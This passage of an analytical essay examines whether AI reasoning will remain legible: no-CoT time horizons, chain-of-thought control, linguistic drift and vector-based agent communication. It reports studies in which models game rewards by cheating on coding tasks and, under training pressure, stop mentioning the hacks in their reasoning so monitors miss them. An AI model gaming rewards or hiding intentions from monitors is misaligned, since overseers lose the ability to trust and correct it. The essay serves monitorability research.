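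None of this requires more serial depth. A model with 94 layers can learn to use them better by doing more in parallel, remembering more intermediate results it would otherwise have to compute, and taking shorter routes to the answer. Irving's objection to depth limits applies most directly here. Pachocki's factor of two limits how many steps Astra can take in a row, but it doesn't limit how much a model can do in those steps, which has been rising.

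Models can also improve without lower perplexity. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that if the perplexity of their base models never changed, open models would improve 52% as fast as the best open models actually have (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Most of this progress presumably comes from post-training and from letting models reason for longer, which produces more text. A company that stopped lowering perplexity would therefore have to rely more on written reasoning to keep improving its models. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading closed models, because companies spend far more on post-training them.

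### Reinforcement learning and control over the text

The November result on reinforcement learning reversed what OpenAI had seemed to find eight months earlier. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or to end every sentence with a given word. A model's score was the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

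All 13 models scored poorly, between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning on maths in one open model with 7 billion parameters, whose score dropped by more than a factor of ten. This suggested that the companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning might protect readable reasoning.

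That hope did not hold for Astra. OpenAI found that, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Without matching for length, Astra would have had an easier task because its reasoning is shorter.

The March and November findings may both be right for the training each study examined. Training on maths problems with checkable answers rewards only the correct answer, so a small model trained only on them could well lose its ability to follow unrelated instructions about style. A commercial agent's training is much more varied. It rewards following instructions, writing to people and working with other AIs, and a model that learns to adjust its wording in those settings could carry the habit over to its private reasoning. This explanation fits the first cause Pachocki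 listed, though neither study proves it.

Google has published a small experiment on what happens when training does put pressure on the reasoning itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes it from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The experiment counted *reward hacks*, in which a model gets its reward without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the text. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

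So a model can keep doing something but largely stop writing about it, even when its architecture is unchanged and it still writes in good English. OpenAI tries to avoid this by not training on the chain of thought directly. But developers and their models differ. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its reasoning in October 2026 than any other current model, and even weaker Gemini models had more than OpenAI's. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the test for it did not exist yet.

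The effect of model-generated data is harder to explain and could have several sources. Text written by AI systems contains many examples of models following instructions about how to write, and a growing part of the internet discusses how companies read chains of thought. Whatever the mechanism, this influence will be difficult to remove, because AI systems are writing more of the world's text and code, and more of the data that companies use to train new models.

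### How long Astra can work without writing

Researchers measure no-CoT capability with a *time horizon*. They record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then test how often a model can do the same tasks with no written reasoning. The 50% no-CoT time horizon is the task length, measured in the time skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on maths before its release. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra was by far the best GPT model at working without a chain of thought, with a time horizon of around 30 minutes, well above the trend from earlier models. AISI cautions that it had little time for testing, and that the figure may be too high because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data. Such contamination is a bigger problem for this test than for most, because a remembered answer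 looks the same as one reached by silent reasoning.

An outside analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), used rougher methods and reached a similar range, with 15 to 40 minutes likely and 8 minutes to an hour possible. Much of the uncertainty arises because the test tasks are now too short. If a model solves nearly all of them, researchers can tell that its time horizon is longer than the longest task, but not how much longer. The analysis calls for tests with longer tasks. It also finds that unwritten reasoning ability has been growing significantly faster than before.

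The December compilation adds a third estimate, reported in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI, so the details may be inaccurate. Barlark gives a horizon of 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with a range of 15 to 50, and projects hour-long tasks in 2027 if the trend continues. The compilation also includes a test of the link with perplexity on 25 open models, using one team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. Private text is a sensible choice because models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

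Some of these figures bear on whether looping matters. OpenAI fitted its trend line between perplexity and no-CoT capability to a set of models that included Astra, and Astra appeared to be on trend. But if Astra were an outlier, including it would have pulled the line towards it. Barlark reports that when draganover fitted the line without Astra, the model was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above on another. Both could do much more without writing out their reasoning than their perplexity would predict.

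Looping would explain that, and draganover argues that architectural changes such as Astra's can raise no-CoT ability beyond what perplexity accounts for. Contaminated tests or a change in the training data would also explain the deviation. It is less impressive than it sounds, because its size depends on how close the earlier models happen to be to the line. If there are only a few and they scatter very little, even a moderate jump amounts to many standard deviations. Still, a gap this wide on two benchmarks is hard to explain by a general rise in ability alone. Most likely, better pretraining caused much of the improvement and something else, quite possibly looping, added to it.

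Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. draganover asks every leading company to publish how its models' no-CoT horizons relate to their perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

Evidence of the wider decline also comes from outside OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. In May, AISI predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode unless someone intervened. By December, its researchers had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

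### Less text without neuralese

Ordinary scaling can therefore shrink the written share of a model's reasoning while the model remains a transformer that writes English. As a rough example, suppose a model does a job that takes a person eight hours, and must write something down whenever it reaches the end of its no-CoT horizon. Raising that horizon from 5 minutes to 30 would reduce the number of times it has to write from 96 to 16, and each note could leave out six times as much reasoning.

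The real decline is slower than this for two reasons. First, a 50% horizon is the length of task a model completes only half the time. A model that did 16 stretches in a row, each with an even chance of success, would get the whole job right about once in 65,000 attempts. To be reliable, it has to work in much shorter stretches and check what it has written. Second, the jobs get longer. If the same model moves on to work that takes a person 48 hours, it needs 96 notes again. The number of notes falls only if unwritten ability grows faster than the length of the tasks people give to AI. Astra's unwritten ability seems to have jumped, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

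Text would also remain useful to the model long after it stopped being useful to a monitor. A monitor needs to see the steps that reveal what a model intends, and these may be easy enough to fit in a single forward pass without being written down, even when the whole job takes thousands of written tokens. Natural language could therefore remain the main medium of AI reasoning by almost any measure, including Roger's, while people learn less from it each year.

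People did or at least approved all of this. OpenAI's staff chose Astra's design and decided how far to scale its pretraining, and neither choice needed an automated researcher. Automation would mostly affect the speed. Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development. If they find ways to lower perplexity faster, unwritten reasoning will improve faster too, even if no system chooses vectors over words. They would also produce much more of the model-generated data that Wang and colleagues found can weaken the link between reasoning and text.

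A limit on perplexity, which OpenAI has suggested as a way to pace AI development, would slow the first of these effects but would not stop both. Ivanov estimates that a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, and Barlark reports the compilation's conclusion that unwritten reasoning could keep improving even if perplexity were frozen. Loops are one way this could happen.

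## Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary English

A model can also gradually stop writing in a way that people can follow, even if its architecture and the amount it writes stay the same. Researchers call this *linguistic drift*. Information still has to pass through tokens, but a person reading those tokens learns little. Drift can happen during ordinary reinforcement learning, without a technical breakthrough.

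An early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model became very good at maths but often mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, even though this slightly lowered its scores.

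### Why the reward ignores readability

DeepSeek used a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as did Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gets 4 of 16 attempts right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token in an attempt more or less likely according to that attempt's score. A correct attempt written in fragments gets the same credit as one written in clear English. Words that didn't contribute to the answer get credit too, so the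 model can learn to repeat an irrelevant phrase that happens to appear in several correct attempts.

The reward doesn't push the model away from English either. If a change of wording doesn't affect the answer, the reward's effects on that wording cancel out on average, so the text should drift slowly in no consistent direction rather than toward a private code.

A penalty on length pushes a model toward shorter reasoning text, which can become hard for people to read. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and training subtracts 0.0001 for every token. A 2,000-token solution loses 0.2 and a 1,200-token solution loses 0.12, so the shorter one gains as much as it would from an 8-point rise in the chance of being right. The model can save the first tokens by cutting repetition, which also helps human readers. After that it can drop articles and linking words, and then shorten "subtract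 12 from both sides, which gives *x* = 7" to "−12, x7". The model may still be able to use its notes when people can no longer follow them, and nothing in the reward discourages this. Companies have a strong reason to use such penalties, because every token takes time and money to produce.

### How often the reasoning becomes illegible

Arun Jose tested 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025) and used another language model to grade how readable their reasoning was. He found that reinforcement learning on outcomes often made the reasoning illegible to both people and AI monitors, except in Anthropic's Claude models. The models with illegible reasoning still wrote readable final answers. Legibility got worse as the questions got harder.

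Jose found mixed evidence on whether the illegible parts of the reasoning help models answer correctly. When models had to answer using only the legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%. But when he sampled many attempts at the same questions, he found no correlation between how legible an attempt was and whether it was right.

The first result shows that models use the garbled text, but it may exaggerate how much, because deleting passages leaves gaps in the reasoning that could hurt performance even if the missing words had no special value. The second result makes it unlikely that the garbled text is a better language for thinking. If it were, attempts that contained more of it should have succeeded more often. Jose considers several explanations, including steganography (hiding a message inside text that seems to be something else) and leftover tokens of the kind that GRPO can reinforce by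 accident. His results fit leftover tokens better than they fit a private code that improves reasoning.

Drift is also not inevitable. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated on tasks with a different structure. After this training, GPT-OSS still stated its plans in plain English, often writing "let's cheat" in its chain of thought.

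### Decoding text that people can't read

Interpretability tools may be able to decode reasoning that people can't read. Ching Fang and Samuel Marks tested this in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and to answer in normal English. Then they took hidden states from the middle of the network and converted each one into the word it most resembled, a technique called the *logit lens*. This translated much of the encoded reasoning and worked best in the intermediate-to-late layers. They could reconstruct whole transcripts by adding automated paraphrasing, without any examples of the code and its translation.

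The result is encouraging, but ROT-13 is an easy case. Every encoded word stands for exactly one English word, and the model knew English before it learned the cipher, so finding English words inside the network is unsurprising. A shorthand that developed during training might have symbols with no English equivalent.

Checking a translation is also harder when nobody knows the right answer. The online essay *Reflections on Neuralese* discusses an older experiment in which two AI agents saw the same pair of bird pictures. One agent knew which bird had a star and had to tell the other using vectors. Researchers trained a translator to work out from the message which picture had the star. This works when the agents are trying to cooperate. But suppose a user asks for secure code, and the model's reasoning could mean either "I will write this faithfully" or "I will deceive the user". Both follow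 from the same request, so a translator that has learned only to recover the request would translate them identically. The essay makes this point about vectors, but it applies equally to a private dialect made of tokens.

### When the same training makes reasoning easier to monitor

Xiong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve monitorability even when it rewards only accuracy and format. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for 800 steps on various kinds of data. In most of their tests, they added a hint to a question and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

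monitorability = share of influenced answers the monitor flags × share of uninfluenced answers it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and clears 75% of the others scores 0.60. One that flags everything scores 0.

| Training data | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
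| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability improved mostly at the start of the runs, and with maths data some of that improvement then disappeared. The improvement didn't depend on the models becoming more capable, which they did in most runs, since the correlation between capability and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative.

Part of the explanation seems to be that training made the models' output less varied. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model on fewer ways of solving a problem, and a small set of familiar patterns may be easier for a monitor to follow. On medical questions, the DeepSeek model tended to be less monitorable when its output was more random (a correlation of −0.82).

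Less reassuringly, monitorability rose as the models attended more to the question and less to the reasoning when producing their answers. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, because the reasoning might be a plausible story that the model doesn't rely on. To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed with it. This measure agreed well with the first one on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but much less consistently for the DeepSeek model.

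In the same experiments, the DeepSeek model was easier to monitor when trained with a tighter length limit, which complicates the worry about shorthand. Its monitorability averaged 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although it did slightly better on its tasks with the higher limit. Longer attempts may have allowed more rambling, so a moderate limit could have removed text that only made monitoring harder. These results don't show what would happen under a limit tight enough to make the model drop words it needs.

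These results can be compatible with Jose's because the two studies measured different things. A chain of thought can mention a hint clearly but be gibberish elsewhere, or be in perfect English without ever mentioning the hint. The starting points also matter, since both of Xiong and colleagues' models had learned from long written solutions before this training began and R1-Zero had not. And 800 steps on small models may be too little training for much drift to develop.

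Both studies found worse results with harder problems. When Xiong and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model only on problems it usually got wrong, its average monitorability was 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easier ones. On maths it was 0.06. They suspect that the model succeeded too rarely for the training to settle on consistent patterns. On a set of logic puzzles, scores also fell as the puzzles got larger. AI research involves many hard problems where success is rare, so the favourable results from easy training data may not carry over to systems that do this research.

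In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, training models to follow instructions produced some of the largest gains in monitorability. But such training may also help explain why Pachocki and his colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The same kind of data might therefore make a model's reasoning easier to monitor now while helping the model conceal it later.

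### Readable text with the important part missing

Training directly on the chain of thought can remove information from it without making it harder to read. The Gemini experiment described earlier comes from the safety and security report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and used a training run that was not part of any production model.

Two of the figures that Cheng quotes from the report can be combined to estimate how many hacks were silent, meaning that the model didn't mention them in its reasoning. Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking. Then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were 126 by the end, of which 46 were silent. The number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while the number a monitor could read about would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the signs are an imperfect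 count of hacks.

A legibility test detects text that makes no sense, so it would miss a coherent chain of thought that leaves out a hack. This omission may be worse for safety than gibberish, which at least shows the reader that something is wrong.

Developers still have a reason to try such training, because it can seem to work if they stop early. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), the weaker model GPT-4o could catch o3-mini cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. When the researchers added a similar monitor to the reward, light training produced agents that were more capable and better behaved. With heavier training, agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

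The amount of pressure applied in training probably matters a great deal. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded some of its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but sustained pressure can do a lot, as it did in Google's run.

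### Whether natural language is a local optimum

The AI safety researcher James Chua has argued that natural language is a strong *local optimum* for a model's reasoning, meaning that small changes away from it make the model worse, even if some very different way of thinking would be better. One reason is the lack of training data in any other medium. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that a company moving a finished model away from text would have to pay for retraining, which could cost more than it saved by running the new model.

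The need to answer in text is another obstacle to reasoning without words. A model whose concepts are very different from those in human language has to translate its conclusions before anyone can use them, while a model whose concepts are close to human ones gains less from thinking without words. How far models will move away from human concepts therefore depends on how good those concepts already are for intelligent thought.

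In March 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to change how they write their reasoning, which gives Chua some support. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning increased their control only slightly. An automated search found prompts that worked better, but the improvement transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words. A habit this hard to change looks like a local optimum. But Astra scored much higher six months later, which shows that models can learn to change their style while still reasoning in text.

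The illegible reasoning Jose found is a bigger problem for the argument. His models wrote garbled reasoning and clear answers, so the need to produce readable answers evidently doesn't keep the reasoning readable. The model only has to be able to return to ordinary language at the end. R1-Zero drifted less, mixing two human languages that were both in its training data. One would expect a small departure like that from a model that had learned to think from human text.

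Chua's argument therefore supports the continued use of tokens more strongly than the continued use of English. Replacing tokens with vectors requires new training methods and perhaps a new architecture, but English can drift into shorthand through many small changes, as long as they don't lower the score.

The training data could also change. Much of the data for new models now comes from older ones, and Chua's argument assumes that this data is in natural language too. If companies train new models on reasoning that has already drifted, those models will start from the shorthand, and ordinary English will no longer be the easiest language for them to use. People have good reasons to filter out reasoning they can't read. AI systems doing the research would have less reason to filter it out if they could understand it, unless someone had told them to keep it readable for people.

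Arike cites Eric Drexler's objection that machines able to use rich vectors would be unlikely to find "mouth noises" the best language for thought. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues more precisely that token embeddings occupy very little of the space that vectors can reach, so a model could have useful concepts that no short piece of text expresses. This is an advantage for vectors, but people also lack words for many new ideas and define new terms for them. A model that kept reasoning in tokens could do the same, and automated AI researchers might invent whole vocabularies.

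### What human thought can tell us

People who doubt that machines need language often point to people who seem to think without it. In a book about invention in mathematics by the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, Einstein wrote that he thought in signs and more or less clear images, which he could reproduce and combine at will. He said this "combinatory play" came before any logical construction in words that he could communicate to others. Some people say they can switch their inner voice on and off, and others say they have never had one.

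Arike thinks words are unlikely to be the main medium of human thought, because people with and without an inner voice would then have to reach similar results by completely different mechanisms. It seems simpler to suppose that both groups do most of their thinking in the same wordless way and some people hear words as a by-product. The small study of patients with impaired inner speech adds little to this argument, because it measured inner speech only by testing whether they could rhyme silently.

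Human thinking also provides evidence on the other side, since most people find it hard not to think in words, and many write things down to work through a difficult problem. Arike suggests imagining a game of deception in which the other players can hear your inner voice. Most people would lose far more often, because inner speech reveals a great deal about what a person intends. A monitor needs that information, but the words could reveal it even if the thinking didn't depend on them.

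Choosing a token can remove small errors in a language model's reasoning, and words might do the same for human thought. If a recurrent network had to learn to restrict its internal states in a similar way to think reliably, it would gain less from giving up text. But this benefit comes from using discrete symbols, so a private shorthand would provide it as well as English does, as long as the model can tell the symbols apart.

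The analogy is also weak because brains and transformers differ in serial depth. A brain can go through far more steps in a row without producing a word than a transformer can before it has to write a token. Einstein's wordless thinking is therefore some evidence of what a recurrent network might do, but little evidence about whether a transformer could stop writing. People who work on paper are the closer comparison for a transformer, and often no one else can understand their notes.

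## AI systems that send or produce something other than prose

AI agents can already send each other vectors instead of text, and some of the most important AI results of 2026 were formal proofs too long for anyone to read. One might expect ordinary language to last longest in messages and finished work like these, because they have to make sense to someone other than the model that wrote them.

### Where the word "neuralese" comes from

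"Neuralese" first meant messages between agents. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied small neural networks that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross the same junction without crashing. At every step, each car sent 64 numbers to the other, and training shaped those numbers based only on how well the cars drove. Nobody could tell from the numbers whether the cars were sending their exact positions or just signalling when they entered and left the junction.

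Translating such a code is harder than translating French, because nobody speaks both languages and no text exists in both. Andreas and colleagues got around this by comparing beliefs. Two messages mean the same thing, on their account, if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker sees:

β(*z*, *b*) = *p*(*a* | *z*, *b*)

Here *z* is the message, *b* is what the listener sees, and *a* is what the speaker sees. The translator picks the human phrase whose β is closest to the vector's, averaged over the situations in which they occur. If the average gap, measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of difference between probability distributions), is at most *D*, a listener who chooses sensibly loses at most √(2*D*) in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.02 lowers the reward by at most 0.2.

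A translation can lead the listener to do the right thing and still be false. Andreas and colleagues give an example in which a translator judged only by the listener's actions would translate "hexagon" as "few sides", because that false description happens to make the listener pull the right lever. A translator trained only to help people work smoothly with an AI could therefore mislead them about what the AI was communicating.

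Belief matching beat a more conventional translation method in most of the tests, but it still lost a lot of the meaning. In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to work out from one message which of two situations a car was in, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The listener was right 57% of the time with translated vectors and 77% of the time with messages that people had written. The networks were right 85% of the time with each other's vectors. This was with tiny networks playing a simple game, and with full access to the situations the messages described.

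### Handing over the attention cache

Later systems pass on much more than 64 numbers. For attention, a transformer stores vectors called keys, which later positions use to find relevant tokens, and values, which hold the information they draw from those tokens. Researchers call this store the *KV cache*. If a second model can use the first one's cache, the two can share information without writing or reading a message.

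LatentMAS does this with copies of a single model. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Qiu and colleagues set up teams in which a planner, a critic and a refiner work on a problem before a solver answers it. Each of the first three feeds its last hidden state back in as input for up to 80 steps, much as Coconut does, and then passes its whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. None of this requires training. The researchers calculate one matrix from the model's existing weights to turn each output vector into something close to a normal input.

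Compared with a team that exchanged text in the same order, LatentMAS used 70.8% fewer tokens, ran about four times as fast and scored 2.8% higher on average. On a 2024 maths competition, switching from text to LatentMAS cut the token use of a team built from Qwen3-8B from 38,596 to 8,953 and raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more problem out of 30.

The solver wrote all of those 8,953 tokens, and the same model working alone wrote 12,891. So the team's discussion moved into vectors, but much of the reasoning stayed in text. The discussion still involved substantial hidden computation. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so three agents taking 80 steps each can chain together about 43,000 heavy operations, at five per layer, before any agent writes text. That exceeds Arike's limit of 10,000 but is within Roger's limit of 100,000. Redwood Research's worry about swarms that swap vectors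 therefore already applies to a small model that anyone can download.

Different models need a translator. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, leaving both language models unchanged. Both models read the same question, and the receiver's cache at each layer becomes

new cache = own cache + *F*(own cache, sender's cache)

where *F* is the trained translator. A switch at each layer decides whether to use the addition. With two models of about half a billion parameters each, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while merging the caches took 0.09 seconds.

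Researchers have since tried other ways of joining caches. Khare's CacheFuse (*Think Before You Speak*, 2026) takes a weighted average of the two caches, without a translator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026) first train an adapter to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed itself, then train it to help the receiver answer. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) introduces XKV, which translates between models from different families, even when the receiver hasn't seen what the sender read.

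| System | Models it connects | New training | Cost compared with sending text | Accuracy compared with sending text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Copies of one model | None | About 4 times as fast | 2.8% higher on average |
| Cache-to-Cache | Different models | A translator per pair | 2.5 times as fast on average | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average |
| CacheFuse | Models whose caches have the same shape | None | Up to 12.2 times as fast to the first word of the answer | Higher in three of four pairings |
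| Chen and colleagues' adapter | Different models | An adapter per pair | About a fifth of the computation in one comparison | Higher on tasks like those in training, mixed on others |
| XKV | Different models | A translator per pair | 6.8 times as fast | Higher on four of five datasets |

The time savings are large because writing a message one token at a time is slow. The accuracy gains are less convincing. For example, the sender in Khare's text baseline could write only a one-sentence hint, and the table's CacheFuse results use whichever weighting did best on each test.

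### What the receiver gets from the vectors

A receiver might do better because the cache contains useful information about the question, or because having extra cache helps, whatever it contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these explanations by giving the receiver the cache from a different question.

With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems was 93.68% whether the receiver got the right cache or the wrong one. On medical exam questions, accuracy was 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with the wrong one. Filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 14.7 points, so the receiver did depend on having a normal-looking cache, but it mattered little whether that cache was the right one.

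The result was very different when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues invented facts linking nonsense words, showed them only to the sender, and tested the receiver on them with four-way multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs, but got only about a quarter right when given a cache about irrelevant facts. LatentMAS can therefore carry information, but ordinary benchmarks hardly test this, because the receiver can solve the problems alone.

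Cache-to-Cache did badly on the same test. Its released translator from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B gave 114 to 117 correct answers out of 500 with the right facts and 104 to 126 with the wrong ones. This fits the original paper's averages over four benchmarks, in which a receiver with ordinary extra training scored 41.5%, one connected to a copy of itself scored 46.4%, and one connected to a different model scored 48.0%. The copy added no knowledge from a different model, yet it gave about three-quarters of the improvement.

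Better training may fix this. Chen and Zhang's team hid the question from the receiver, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which still got 91.4% on GSM8K using only the cache of an 8-billion-parameter one. Receivers relying on a written message did far worse, but the sender could have forwarded the question word for word, so that comparison overstates the cache's advantage. A later test was fairer in this respect. Two agents each read some documents before anyone asked a question, and a third had to combine what they had read to answer it. The third agent got 56.0% of answers exactly right with their caches and 23.8% with the full text of their documents. However, the adapter had been trained for this task, which probably explains part of the gap.

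That last setup looks a lot like research, where one agent has read the experiment logs and another knows the code. If vectors are more accurate than text as well as faster, the difference in accuracy is most likely to show up in setups like this.

### Why matching models matter

The main obstacle is that only a network with the right weights can use a vector. CacheFuse needs two caches of the same shape, which Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B have. Even so, when the 8-billion-parameter model worked entirely from the smaller model's cache, its score on a science test fell from 91.2% to 39.2%. Scores for smaller pairs fell to roughly the level of guessing. Trained translators solve this for one pair at a time, so ten different models would need 90 translators to all send vectors to each other, one for each direction between each pair.

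Caches also take up far more space than text. Qwen3-8B stores 73,728 numbers per token (36 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers). At 16 bits per number, the cache for a 1,000-token document takes about 147 megabytes, while the text itself takes a few kilobytes. If a company replaces its model, the new one may not be able to use the old one's saved caches, but it can still read old notes in English.

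Text is therefore likely to remain in use for messages between companies, between different models and across generations of the same model. But a lab that runs thousands of copies of one model in one data centre, as *AI 2027* imagines for automated research, has none of these problems. It could adopt something like LatentMAS by changing the software that runs its models. *SkillMem* (2026) already extends LatentMAS with a memory of reusable skills.

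People invented all of these methods, but full automation would make them more useful because most messages would have no human reader. Zou and colleagues do provide a debugging mode that turns an agent's vectors into text, though such translations are hard to check.

### Predicting sentences as vectors

Other researchers have changed what a model produces. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, whereas Meta's Large Concept Model predicts the next sentence as a single vector. *The Future of AI* (2025), a review, describes the model's three parts. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector of fixed length, the core predicts the next vector from the earlier ones, and a decoder turns the prediction into text or speech. The encoder and decoder come from an earlier Meta project, *SONAR* (2023), and handle text in about 200 languages. The core can therefore work on a sentence without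 information about its original language.

A model that predicts a vector instead of words can end up averaging the plausible continuations. Suppose a story could continue equally well with "She accepted" or "She refused". A language model can give each a probability of 50% and pick one. But if training penalises the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one, the best prediction is the midpoint between the vectors for the two sentences, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. The Meta team therefore also tried diffusion, the method behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and refines it into one specific result.

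Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues report in *Large Concept Models* (2024) that their model did better than existing language models of the same size in many languages it hadn't specifically trained on. One would most expect sentence vectors in a space shared by 200 languages to help with this task, so the result is only weak evidence that they are better for reasoning.

Later work has moved partway back towards tokens. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) still predicts sentence vectors, but during training it decodes each one and scores the words, because training without this step was less stable. According to the paper, the model has no fundamentally new abilities compared with existing language models. Work on the vectors continued with *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which covers text and speech in many languages. No leading AI company has announced a flagship model that predicts whole sentences as vectors.

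These vectors are also easier to read than Coconut's. Each lies in a space that has a decoder, so a monitor could turn each step into a sentence. The sentence might leave out something the vector contains, but it would be a reasonable first guess. A strict rule against feeding vectors back into a model would ban this design along with much less readable ones.

### Vectors for what a camera sees

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) also predicts vectors, usually representing a missing or future part of its input. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) applies this to questions about images and video. According to *TrajPred* (2026), one part of the model turns the video into vectors, another turns the correct answer into a target vector, and a predictor learns to predict the target from the video and the question.

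This way, the model doesn't have to learn irrelevant details of wording. "A man pours milk into a glass" and "milk is being poured" have few tokens in common, but their vectors can be close together, so either would count as nearly right. VL-JEPA had half as many trainable parameters as a model trained to predict tokens, but did better when both used the same vision component and training data. It could also decode vectors into text only when needed, which cut the number of decodings by a factor of about 2.85 with similar performance.

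*TrajPred* later adapted the design to recognise what surgical instruments are doing in videos, and the survey *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) lists related designs for images, video and networks of linked data. Most of this work involves recognition or retrieval. It suggests that a robot or a camera system may have little use for words most of the time, but it provides little evidence about whether vectors would be better than words for a 50-step argument.

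### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal languages have had a much bigger effect on what leading AI systems produce. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians then adopted it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the prominent mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof of his.

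In Lean, "if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd" can be written as `odd n → odd (n * n)`. Anyone who learns the notation can read that line, but whole proofs are hard to read because they are so long. Mathematicians leave out steps their readers will find obvious, while a Lean proof has to include every step. When Anthropic had Claude write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved on paper, the result was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

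Dozens of copies of Claude worked on that proof and built on each other's theorems. An agent can use another's theorem by reading its one-line statement and trusting that Lean has checked its proof. So agents can also send each other messages in a formal language, which, unlike English or a vector, can guarantee that the message is true.

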